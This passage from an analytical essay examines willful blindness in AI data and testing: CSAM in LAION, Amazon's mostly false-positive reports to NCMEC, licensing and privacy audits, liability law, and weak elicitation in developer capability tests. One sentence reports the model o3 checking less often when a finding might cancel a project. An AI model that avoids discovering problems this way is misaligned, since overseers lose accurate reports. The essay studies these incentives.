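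LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023, when the study came out. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) describes the cleaned version that LAION released the following August. LAION used lists from child-protection organisations to find and remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 validated ones. Many of the links were probably dead already. The lists cover only material those organisations know about, so the cleaned version may still include abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

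### Was anyone willfully blind?

No court has applied the two-part test from *Global-Tech* to LAION. The public evidence is mixed, both on whether LAION believed that abuse images were highly probable and on whether it deliberately avoided confirming this.

LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of CSAM in their datasets as early as 2021, 404 Media reports. When a researcher asked how LAION dealt with illegal material, its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that they had tried to remove it "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". His reply suggests he thought a few items might have slipped through, but not that he thought this highly probable. Someone who had worked through the numbers might have been surer. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures. But the test for willful blindness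 depends on what LAION's people actually believed, not on what they should have concluded.

The second part is harder to satisfy, because LAION did several things that someone trying not to know would be unlikely to do. It published the list, the labels and a search page, and Thiel could do his study only because the data was open. Outsiders can't inspect data this way when developers keep it secret, and Thiel suspected that those developers' models had the same problem to varying degrees.

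The strongest criticism of LAION is that it did not consult a child-safety organisation while assembling the dataset. Thiel said it could have filtered out all the known abuse images by doing so. Instead, LAION used its own software to describe each picture and searched the descriptions for unwanted keywords, some of which made little sense for the purpose. It later cleaned up the dataset using outside lists, which suggests that such help was available.

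The check would have taken some effort. Thiel recalled that the matching service he used accepted five queries a second by default, and at that speed 5.85 billion pictures would take 37 years. LAION would have needed a faster arrangement, or a list it could run on its own computers. The law also barred LAION from searching for the material itself. That was a good reason to call in a specialist, but it did not justify going without one.

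LAION looks closer to reckless than willfully blind, because it saw a risk, took weak precautions and went ahead. Sarch's wider definition, which requires only serious suspicion, fits a little better, though it would still matter whether anyone at LAION considered consulting a child-safety organisation and decided against it. Musselman, the clinic owner, had been warned repeatedly that her source was unreliable. LAION had also received warnings about pornography, and apparently some about worse material, but before Thiel's study nobody had measured how much its filter missed.

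Companies that trained on the data were less involved in assembling it, but they had more information about it. They had LAION's warnings, the published audits and a score for each picture showing how likely it was to be explicit. Thiel said that most of the CSAM he found was among pictures that LAION's software had scored as very probably explicit, and that the developers of the first models had trained on those pictures too. A developer could have avoided most of the known abuse images, without searching for them, by leaving out the pictures with those high scores.

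In the developers' defence, the audits had reported pornography, most of which is legal, and a team might never have connected it to CSAM, which would be negligence at worst. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B's development and used parts of it for its Stable Diffusion models, told reporters in December 2023 that it had trained on a filtered subset. The strength of that defence depends on what the filter removed, and Thiel's account of the early models suggests that it left a great deal in.

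Anyone who has kept an unfiltered copy since Thiel's study can hardly deny suspecting what is in it. At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of nobody who had withdrawn a trained model because of his findings.

Two lawsuits allege that AI companies trained models on sexual abuse material, though no court has yet tested these allegations. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that a class action over sexual images of children now includes Stability AI alongside SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing the suit, alleges that Stability AI trained its models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards. The firm alleges both knowledge and recklessness, accusing both companies of knowing that their models could produce such images and of making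 a "reckless business decision". In a separate suit described in CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, victims allege that xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, trained Grok on real recordings of their abuse.

### Missing licences and stray passports

Other auditors have looked for missing permissions and personal information, which are far more common than CSAM. For *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), legal and machine-learning experts traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources, creators and licences. On popular hosting sites, licences were missing in more than 70% of cases, and error rates exceeded 50%. A developer who checks only the hosting site will often find no licence or an incorrect one.

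Even a correct licence can mislead if the dataset it covers was built from other datasets with stricter terms. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), LG AI Research used an AI agent to trace these dependencies. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, the agent found that only 605 (21%) could be used commercially once it had taken into account everything they were built from. LG reports that the agent was more accurate than human experts, though a court might read some of the licences differently.

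In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures. They examined 0.1% of it and found thousands of identity documents and similar items, including passports, driving licences and credit cards, as well as more than 800 job applications that they could link to real people. If the sample is typical, the whole collection contains around 800,000 such applications. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed about 102 million.

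Like LAION, CommonPool's creators took a precaution that turned out to be much weaker than it sounded: they used software to blur faces. Such a precaution can make ignorance look reasonable, because a manager who hears that the faces have been blurred has less reason to check for them. The manager would need someone to measure how many faces the software missed.

The audits also make it harder for later developers to deny having suspected anything. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of a billion Common Crawl web addresses in which software classified 155 million as sensitive. A team that scraped pictures in 2015 might never have thought about passports, but a team doing so now, with these results in print, would struggle to claim that. Its belief would still be general, like FedEx's about its packages, and would satisfy only the first part of the test. But that belief is enough to give rise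 to Sarch's duty to inform oneself, at least where checking is easy.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scanned its training data for child sexual abuse material before using the data, and reported what the scan flagged to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports from American companies to the police. In July 2025, NCMEC's figures showed 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and the New York Times reported that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports after scanning its training data, but the public misunderstood them for six months.

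In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated pictures. They came from hash matching on data gathered for training, nearly all of it from outside sources such as the public web. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn blames much of the confusion on NCMEC's form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a picture made by a model or for an old photograph found in training data. Pfefferkorn had discussed this ambiguity with NCMEC almost a year earlier.

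The correction in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* (2026) also needed correcting. It described Amazon's reports as known abuse images of real victims, though it warned that many might be false matches. Amazon had told Bloomberg that it set its scanner to accept loose matches so as not to miss anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives (flagged items that aren't CSAM).

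The percentage was very high indeed. In a letter to the Senate on 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) gave the results of a human review of everything it had flagged in 2025:

| Amazon's scan of public web data, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Items flagged, removed and reported | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as CSAM on human review | 4,376 |
| False positives, retracted | 1,093,671 (99.60%) |

Only about one report in 250 was correct. If the same rate held in the first half of the year, the 380,000 reports behind the alarming headlines contained roughly 1,500 pictures or videos of abuse.

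The scanner wrongly flagged only a small share of the items it examined. Amazon's transparency report states that it scanned "billions" of items. Even if that means only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one clean item in 1,800. CSAM is so rare in web data that nearly every item scanned is clean, so even that low error rate produces about a million mistakes. The loose setting was sensible for removing material before training, since Amazon lost only about a million harmless items out of billions, but it was a bad choice for reporting, because Amazon sent every flag to NCMEC without having a person check it.

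### What Amazon's system did not keep

NCMEC complained mainly that it could do nothing with the reports. In a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2026), it told Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" in 2025. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports lacked the flagged file, its fingerprint, and any indication of where Amazon had found it. Investigators therefore couldn't look for the person who had posted the picture or ask a website to take it down.

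Grassley opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies in April 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) reports NCMEC's account that an Amazon representative described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about flagged material or any user linked to it. The account is secondhand, but the design it describes sounds very like the deliberate step that *Global-Tech* requires.

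Amazon gave a more innocent explanation in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, 2026). It said that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would not contain enough information to act on, because the data came from third parties. It also said it kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its others. Unlike a photo-storage service, a company that scans a copy of the public web has no customer it can name as the uploader. There are also good reasons to keep abuse images away from staff and off company servers.

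These points explain the missing users and files better than the missing web addresses. A web address does not identify a customer or expose anyone to an abuse image, and it is what NCMEC most needs to get a picture removed. In January Amazon said that it did not have the data for an actionable report "because of how this data is sourced". By 22 April it had given NCMEC addresses, "where available", for the items it had confirmed. So at least some of the addresses either existed all along or could be recovered. Amazon does not explain in its letter or its transparency report why the original reports left them out.

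Amazon searched its data for CSAM, removed what it found and filed a million reports with the authorities, so it did not avoid knowing that the material was there. A company that wanted deniability would be unlikely to do this. Willful blindness also requires believing that a fact is highly probable, and Amazon had no such belief about any particular flagged item, because hardly any of the flags were correct. It could have had people review the items to learn which flags were correct, but it apparently did so only after reporting them, although it knew that false positives were common.

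If Amazon avoided learning something, it was most plausibly where the material came from. Tracing the confirmed items might have forced it to drop a supplier, exclude a website or answer awkward questions about how it gathers data. The AI model o3 looked less often when finding a problem might mean cancelling a project, and a company could have a similar reason not to keep addresses. But nobody has published evidence that Amazon thought this way. Engineers might have left the addresses out because they were designing a filter, which only has to identify what to delete. As in the Street View case, design documents and emails would show why the information wasn't kept.

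The philosophical accounts also don't quite fit this case. Sarch's duty to inform oneself concerns harm that one's own conduct may cause. Amazon had already removed the flagged items, so not knowing where they came from did not make its models any more dangerous. It did fail to help children whose pictures were still online, and it made NCMEC's work harder by sending many empty reports. Those are faults, but they are closer to carelessness about other people's work than to deliberately avoiding the facts.

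Amazon has since changed its process. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes: people now confirm each detection on the public web before Amazon reports it, and reports include the source address, the file and its name. Amazon also added filters to reduce false positives. In August 2026 NCMEC wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. NCMEC isn't fully independent of Amazon, which helps fund it and has a seat on its board, but it had criticised Amazon in March.

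### Clean data or little scanning?

In January 2026 an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that all the other companies together had made only "a handful of reports" about training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later put the number of reports of CSAM in training data for 2025 at more than 12,000, excluding Amazon's. The official may have been comparing that number with a million, or may not yet have seen the full count.

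The 12,000 reports from other companies make Amazon look less unusual. Before the review, Amazon appeared to have found about 90 times as much as the others combined. But only 4,376 of its items were confirmed, and the other companies filed nearly three times that many reports. This comparison is also unreliable, because NCMEC does not say how many of the 12,000 were confirmed or which companies sent them. The official did say that other companies' reports included details the police could use.

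The large developers have disclosed little about their own scanning. The table shows what they told Bloomberg, with Amazon's figures from its later review.

| Company | Does it scan training data for CSAM? | What has it found? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, billions of items | 4,376 confirmed items in 2025 |
| Google | Yes | Possible CSAM, which it reported; no figure given |
| OpenAI | Yes | Possible CSAM, which it reported; no figure given |
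| Meta | Yes | No comment on whether it has found any |
| Anthropic | Yes | Has reported none from its training data |

A company that finds few abuse images may have clean data, or it may have scanned very little. Suppose that one picture in a million on the web is a known abuse image, and that a good scanner catches 90% of these. A company that scans four billion pictures will find about 3,600. A company that takes its pictures from the same websites but scans only ten million will find about nine, and one that scans nothing will find none. The company with no findings will look the best, even though its data may be the worst. But we would also expect no findings from a company that scanned everything and had bought its pictures from a well-run archive, or from one that trained mainly on text.

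Some evidence suggests that part of the explanation is that companies do little scanning. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, told Bloomberg that there had been "a big shift in the last year" in the number of companies asking for help with cleaning datasets. This suggests that many had not been cleaning them before. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies were registered to send it reports, but only 78 had chosen to receive its list of fingerprints. Most of those companies don't build AI models, and some use other lists, so the figure shows only that checking against this list is far from routine.

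To tell the explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many items each company scanned, how loosely it matched them, and how many flags human reviewers confirmed. Amazon has been vague about how many items it scanned but has published the exact number of confirmed flags, and the other four companies have disclosed less.

Amazon also drew the most criticism over training data. It was the only one of the eight companies in Grassley's inquiry whose listed failings concerned such data. Some of the criticism was fair, because Amazon sent in reports that nobody could use and let the public misread them for half a year. If it had reviewed its flags first and included the addresses, it would have filed 4,376 useful reports and probably attracted little attention. Critics objected to how Amazon handled the results, not to the scan itself, and Techdirt argued that companies ought to find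 and remove such material.

Executives elsewhere may not draw that distinction. They saw a competitor search its data voluntarily and then appear in headlines about child abuse, with a total 250 times too high. A company that had not scanned its data would have had no total to publish and would have broken no reporting rule. Shehan (2026) told senators on NCMEC's behalf, in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, that online platforms must report apparent abuse once they have actual knowledge of it, but the reporting requirement does not oblige them to look for it.

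## When does the law make it safer not to look?

The reporting rule that Shehan described to senators gives companies an incentive not to search for problems. If a company has a legal duty only once it knows about a problem, and it may choose whether to search, then searching can only add to its duties. It pays for the search even if it finds nothing, and it has to act on any problem it finds.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its scraped pictures include abuse images. Suppose also that a scan would cost $1 million and that, if it found any, the developer would spend another $10 million removing them, reporting them and defending lawsuits. The expected cost of looking is then $6 million. Not looking costs nothing if the law attaches no consequences to images that nobody has noticed.

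A legal shield that saved the developer $8 million in lawsuits would cut the expected cost of looking to $2 million, but not looking would still cost nothing. So a shield alone can't make looking the cheaper choice. That takes some other pressure, such as conscience, worried customers, or a law that makes the developer pay for harm it failed to notice.

### A duty to report but not to search

The rule Shehan described is section 2258A of the federal criminal code. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, it requires an online provider to report as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence.

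Congress has sharply increased the fines for providers that know about abuse and don't report it. The U.S. Code (2022) set a maximum fine of $150,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and $300,000 for a later one. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the current U.S. Code raises these to $850,000 and $1 million. The higher fines make it riskier to know about abuse and not report it, but they don't apply to a provider that never found out.

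A prosecutor could argue that a willfully blind provider has actual knowledge, but would need evidence of more than a failure to search, such as an order to delete users' complaints unread. The section expressly allows providers not to search, so not searching could hardly count as the deliberate step that willful blindness requires. The reporting duty also covers only companies that provide communication services or online storage and processing. A firm that just scrapes pictures and sells them to developers may have no duty to report.

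Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching optional. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching private papers or messages, but it doesn't restrict a company that searches its own systems. If the law required companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents, and defendants could ask judges to exclude any evidence they found.

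In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without an employee opening the files. A police investigator then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because the investigator had learned more than Google had, and it threw out the conviction. If a Google employee had opened the files first, the police could probably have opened them without a warrant.

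The constitutional argument is strong for private messages but much weaker for training data copied from the public web, because nobody can expect much privacy on a page that anyone can open. British regulators draw a similar line in new rules that would require large platforms to search for abuse images only in what users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

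### When testing is itself a crime

Possession law also discourages looking. Federal law punishes people who knowingly possess abuse images, so a developer with an unnoticed image in its data commits no possession offence until someone finds it. People who promptly destroy or report what they find have a defence, but only if they had fewer than three images, and a scan of scraped data could easily find more. But another section protects providers when they make required reports, and prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a company for scanning and reporting in good faith.

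Testing a finished model is riskier. Developers usually look for dangerous abilities by red teaming, which means attacking their own model as a malicious user would. When they test for abuse images, a successful attack produces an illegal picture. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that some developers therefore test only with harmless stand-ins, and others avoid such testing altogether.

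The law is also somewhat unclear, especially for pictures that show no real child. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British courts would not accept an American ruling on AI-made images.

Cleaning the training data doesn't remove the need to test, because a model can combine concepts that appear only separately in that data. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. The models could still produce such a picture. In a related experiment they describe, researchers used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and removed 94% of the pictures of children from a training set. The model could still draw children wearing glasses. A developer could therefore remove every abuse image from its data and still not know whether its model can make new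 ones.

The organisations allowed to handle this material are often badly placed to do the testing. Hotlines such as NCMEC can store abuse images but cannot directly test whether a model produces them. The police can, but may lack the money or expertise. Rust-Smith, of the non-profit Thorn, said his team would do more testing if there weren't "so much uncertainty" about which parts were legally risky (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

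A developer that skips these tests has a better excuse than the team lead who wouldn't spend an hour reading a sample. But the excuse covers only the illegal tests. The developer can still try harmless stand-ins, work with people who have legal access, or delay the release. A developer that never wanted to know can also use the law as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sincere.

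### Three attempts to protect people who look

In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting abuse images in scraped training data. AI developers and companies that specialise in collecting training data would be immune from lawsuits over detecting, removing or reporting such images in accordance with the framework. The immunity would not cover intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence, and the bill would leave section 2258A unchanged.

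The liability shield is narrower than its sponsors suggest. Senator John Cornyn's office, in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), said the bill would protect companies acting in good faith from punishment for accidentally handling abuse images that their crawlers collected. But the bill protects companies only for detecting, removing and reporting the images, not for collecting them or training models on them. If a victim sued a developer for training a model on her pictures, the shield probably wouldn't help, and the developer's own scan might be her best evidence. The phrase "cause of action" also suggests that the bill blocks civil suits but not criminal charges.

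In July 2026 the tracking site PolicySoup still listed the bill as with the Senate Commerce Committee, where it went the day it was introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who wrote to NCMEC about Amazon's reports, told Mithani that Congress should protect companies from prosecution when they red-team their models for abuse images. Her proposed safe harbour would cover testing models rather than scanning data. Because offenders could pose as testers, she would limit it to a company's employees and contractors. Some states, including Arkansas, already exempt such testing from their own laws, but they cannot protect anyone from federal charges.

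The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a promise not to prosecute. It did something like this in 2022 for security researchers who break into computer systems in good faith to find weaknesses. But a later administration could withdraw the promise, just as it could revoke an executive order. Pfefferkorn has also found that some people in Congress dislike the idea because it would help large technology companies, which they would rather punish. Federal testers still lacked clear protection in April 2026, when OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asked for it.

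In November 2025 the UK government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that the threat of criminal liability stopped developers from testing their models, and it proposed authorising AI developers and charities as testers. Parliament included the proposal in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a power for the Secretary of State to permit particular organisations to do this testing. The power protects nobody until a minister makes regulations and names the testers.

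The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains three quite different rules about ignorance:

| Conduct | When ignorance helps |
|---|---|
| Possessing or supplying a tool made for creating child abuse images | Only if the person did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect |
| Hosting such a tool after a user uploads it | Until the provider knows, after which it must promptly remove the tool |
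| Making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | Not a defence in itself, but taking all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use is |

The hosting rule gives a provider the same reason not to look as section 2258A does, but the "cause to suspect" rule does not, because a willfully blind person always has cause to suspect. The last rule goes further by rewarding precautions directly. It came into force on 29 June 2026, when the two rules on child abuse tools were still due to take effect in August.

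An amendment paper published by the UK Parliament shows that Baroness Kidron and three colleagues in the House of Lords proposed requiring online services to assess the risk that people will use them to create abuse images. The enacted section on image generators does not include that duty.

### Copying books without knowing

Copyright law gives a developer less reason to avoid looking at its own data. Copying a protected book without permission is direct infringement. Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) explains that the owner does not have to prove intent. The developer is liable even if nobody opened the files, unless the copying is fair use, an American exception that allows some unlicensed copying, such as quoting a book in a review.

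Knowledge does affect the damages. Owners can claim a fixed sum for each work instead of proving their losses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the ordinary and willful ranges:

| Developer's state of mind | Damages per book | For 1,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware, with no reason to suspect infringement | As little as $200 | $200,000 |
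| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $750,000 to $30 million |
| Willful infringement | Up to $150,000 | Up to $150 million |

Courts generally count reckless disregard and willful blindness as willful. A developer that suspects its archive is pirated and refuses to open it should therefore face the same maximum as one that checked and used it anyway. In practice, the developer that refused to look may still do better, because the authors have to prove what its staff suspected, and an unspoken suspicion is much harder to prove than knowledge recorded in an audit report.

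Two lawsuits over shadow libraries, which are websites that give away pirated books, show how a defendant's knowledge matters in such cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. His order stated that a co-founder knew the first collection was pirated when he downloaded it. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion before a jury could decide whether the infringement was willful. The settlement came to roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, which is four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and a fiftieth of the maximum for willful infringement.

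In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, the evidence showed that Meta's employees had worried about using a shadow library called LibGen and that the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Judge Vince Chhabria thought the source of the books might be relevant as evidence of bad faith, but it didn't change his decision. He ruled for Meta on training, mainly because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books.

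Willful blindness mattered little in either case, because people who download books from a well-known pirate site already know almost everything they could learn by asking. It would matter more for a developer that bought a mixed archive from a supplier, heard that part of it was pirated, and told its staff not to ask where the books came from.

### Helping others to copy

When a company's customers do the copying, they are the direct infringers, and the company may instead be liable for contributing. Many lower courts used to hold a company liable if it materially helped and either knew about the infringement or was willfully blind to it.

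Two lawsuits against Cox Communications, an American internet provider, tested those rules. The music company BMG brought the first. Cox objected that infringement notices from BMG's agent contained demands for money, and had set its software to delete them all unread. This is about as clear a deliberate step to avoid knowledge as an automated system allows. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that willful blindness was enough for contributory liability, but negligence was not.

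Sony and other music companies sued Cox the same year because it had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of contributory infringement. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Court now requires intent, which copyright owners can show only if the service provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, even if it knew what some subscribers were doing.

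In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, the Court raised the required mental state from knowledge to something close to purpose. Willful blindness can only substitute for knowledge, so it no longer helps copyright owners in these cases. Neither reading nor deleting every notice would make Cox a contributory infringer. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, complain that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. Many people would say that a company intends a result if it keeps supplying a particular customer while knowing exactly what the customer will do.

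The decision removes a reason to avoid looking, since knowing about infringement no longer puts a provider at legal risk, but it also removes a reason to look. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online services a safe harbour from liability for their users' infringement if they follow certain procedures, such as cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but she objected that internet providers now have little reason to follow those procedures because they "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability". As in the example of the $1 million scan, legal protection is worth little to a company that isn't at risk without it.

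The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright. If a user asks a model for a copy of a protected picture and a court decides that the user made the copy, reading the conversation won't by itself make the company a contributory infringer. If the court decides that the company made the copy, the company's knowledge doesn't affect whether it infringed. Under a separate rule, a company can be liable for infringement it didn't know about if it profited directly from the infringement and had the right and ability to stop it.

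### The service that moderated

In the early 1990s, American libel law came close to punishing online services for reviewing the content they carried. In 1991 a federal judge dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, an early online service, over a newsletter it distributed without review. The judge dismissed the claim because CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter contained. Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. Prodigy published content rules, used software to screen out offensive words, and had volunteers who could delete messages from its bulletin boards.

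In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of those boards that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that Prodigy had acted as a publisher by controlling what appeared on its boards, and so could be liable for the message as a newspaper would be. Prodigy's position was worse than that of a company under section 2258A, which gains duties only over the abuse it finds, because removing some messages made Prodigy responsible for others it had never seen.

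Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, partly to undo that decision. The section bars treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, and separately protects good-faith decisions to remove offensive material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the protection continues even after someone complains. The judges reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would remove lawful messages too readily and have a reason not to moderate.

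Section 230 ended the legal penalty for moderating, but it equally protects services that never moderate. It therefore gives a service no legal reason to look or to avoid looking, and any pressure to look comes from advertisers, users or managers' consciences. It does not block federal criminal charges, so it does not change federal criminal law on abuse images.

AI developers may not get even this neutrality for what their models write, because Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. In ordinary negligence and product liability cases, a developer's checks can also create evidence against it. The Raine family's count of 377 flagged messages comes from OpenAI's own detector, and the family could not have cited such a count against a company with no detector. That company would not necessarily be better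 off, because a jury could find that it should have had one. Negligence is therefore one of the few areas of law where not looking can itself be grounds for liability.

### Shields for careless searches

Shields are meant to ensure that people are not worse off for having looked, but they may also protect people who look carelessly. Under the PROACTIV bill, a developer would lose its protection for gross negligence but not for ordinary carelessness. Suppose a developer follows the federal framework but forgets to update its list of known abuse images, so its scan misses thousands of them. If a victim sued over the failed scan, the developer might argue that the shield covers its detection work. A developer that had never scanned could not make that argument, and it would have done even less for the victim.

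OpenAI's proposal to American states is stricter. It would protect good-faith detection, reporting and red teaming, but not negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. This would keep pressure on companies to search carefully. It would also weaken the protection where companies most want it, because a developer's lawyers could not be sure in advance that a court would find the search careful enough, and some would advise against searching.

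The better compromise is probably to protect the search itself and leave the company responsible for what it does before and after. A developer that scans its data in good faith should not face a possession charge for the pictures its software finds. It should still be liable for training on pictures it had reason to suspect, and for releasing a model after a test showed it was dangerous. The protection should not extend to what a company does with the results. If the law broadly shielded anyone who made inquiries, Musselman, the clinic owner who asked the manufacturer about her billing, could have relied on its answer and kept sending Medicare the bills.

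## Do AI developers avoid testing their models in order not to know?

If a test shows that a model can help people make weapons, its developer may have to delay the launch, pay for safeguards and, if it releases the model anyway, explain that decision to a jury. None of this happens if nobody runs the test. This has led to the charge that AI developers test too little because they would rather not know. As an argument, it goes like this:

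1. Bad results create legal, commercial and moral duties.
2. Developers can foresee this.
3. Many of the tests are optional.
4. So developers will run fewer tests, or weaker ones, than they would if a bad result cost them nothing.

Casper (2023), in *The 6D effect*, wrote that companies avoid putting risks in writing because they are much more likely to lose a lawsuit if their own emails show that they knew of the danger. One of Casper's examples is the Ford Pinto. Ford's leaders had received warnings about the car's fuel system before a fatal crash. Casper also saw a benefit, since an employee can make a company more careful by sending a single email about a risk. A test report is a written record too, so a company has the same motive not to commission one.

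In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argued that the AI developers that warn most honestly about their products create the most evidence against themselves, and they expected company lawyers to push for less candour. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models mathematically how well tests track danger, lists "perverse incentives to engage in low-quality auditing" as a subject for further work.

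These works explain why a developer might be tempted to avoid testing its models. To show that a developer did avoid testing in order not to know the results, we would need evidence of what its people did and why.

### When ignorance pays

Developers' temptation to avoid testing depends on which legal rule applies. If the rule punishes only those who knew of a danger, a developer is better off not knowing. VandeHei and Allen point out that punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant, depend on whether a company knew of the danger and released the product anyway.

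Ignorance helps less in a negligence case, where failing to look can itself count against a company. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) count tests for dangerous capabilities among the precautions that AI companies can take. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so not knowing about a danger would not reduce the ordinary damages it owed. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares strict liability to the rule for people who keep tigers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats liability as a reason to test more.

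Lawyers don't all recommend silence either. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may decide that a company should have foreseen its AI system's unexpected behaviour. So the first step of the argument is true of only some duties, and a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it either way.

### Reports that came late

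When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing its safety tests. In 2025 several of these cards were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

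Other reports were incomplete. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that developers should test a model both before adding safeguards, to learn what it could do if the safeguards failed, and afterwards, to learn whether the safeguards work. Anthropic had reported only the first kind of test for Claude 3.5, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

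A missing report doesn't mean that a company skipped testing. Google said at the time that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and an adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If they were right, the companies had tested their models and were slow to publish the results. Delaying publication would be a poor way to seek deniability, because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand unpublished results as easily as published ones. Haste is a better explanation for the late reports, especially as both companies eventually published model cards.

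*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that transparency from developers is only as valuable as the information they have. If a company never ran a test, a rule requiring it to publish its test results can't reveal what that test would have found.

### Tests that find too little

A developer can also run a test so badly that it finds nothing. Testers have to draw out a model's full abilities, which they call elicitation, by giving it suitable tools, enough time and more than one try. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected cases in which a different method gave a very different score:

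| Test | Developer's first result | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, a set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, when other researchers repeated them |
| Google DeepMind, an AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72, when the company allowed several attempts |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51, in an earlier test by METR, a non-profit evaluator |

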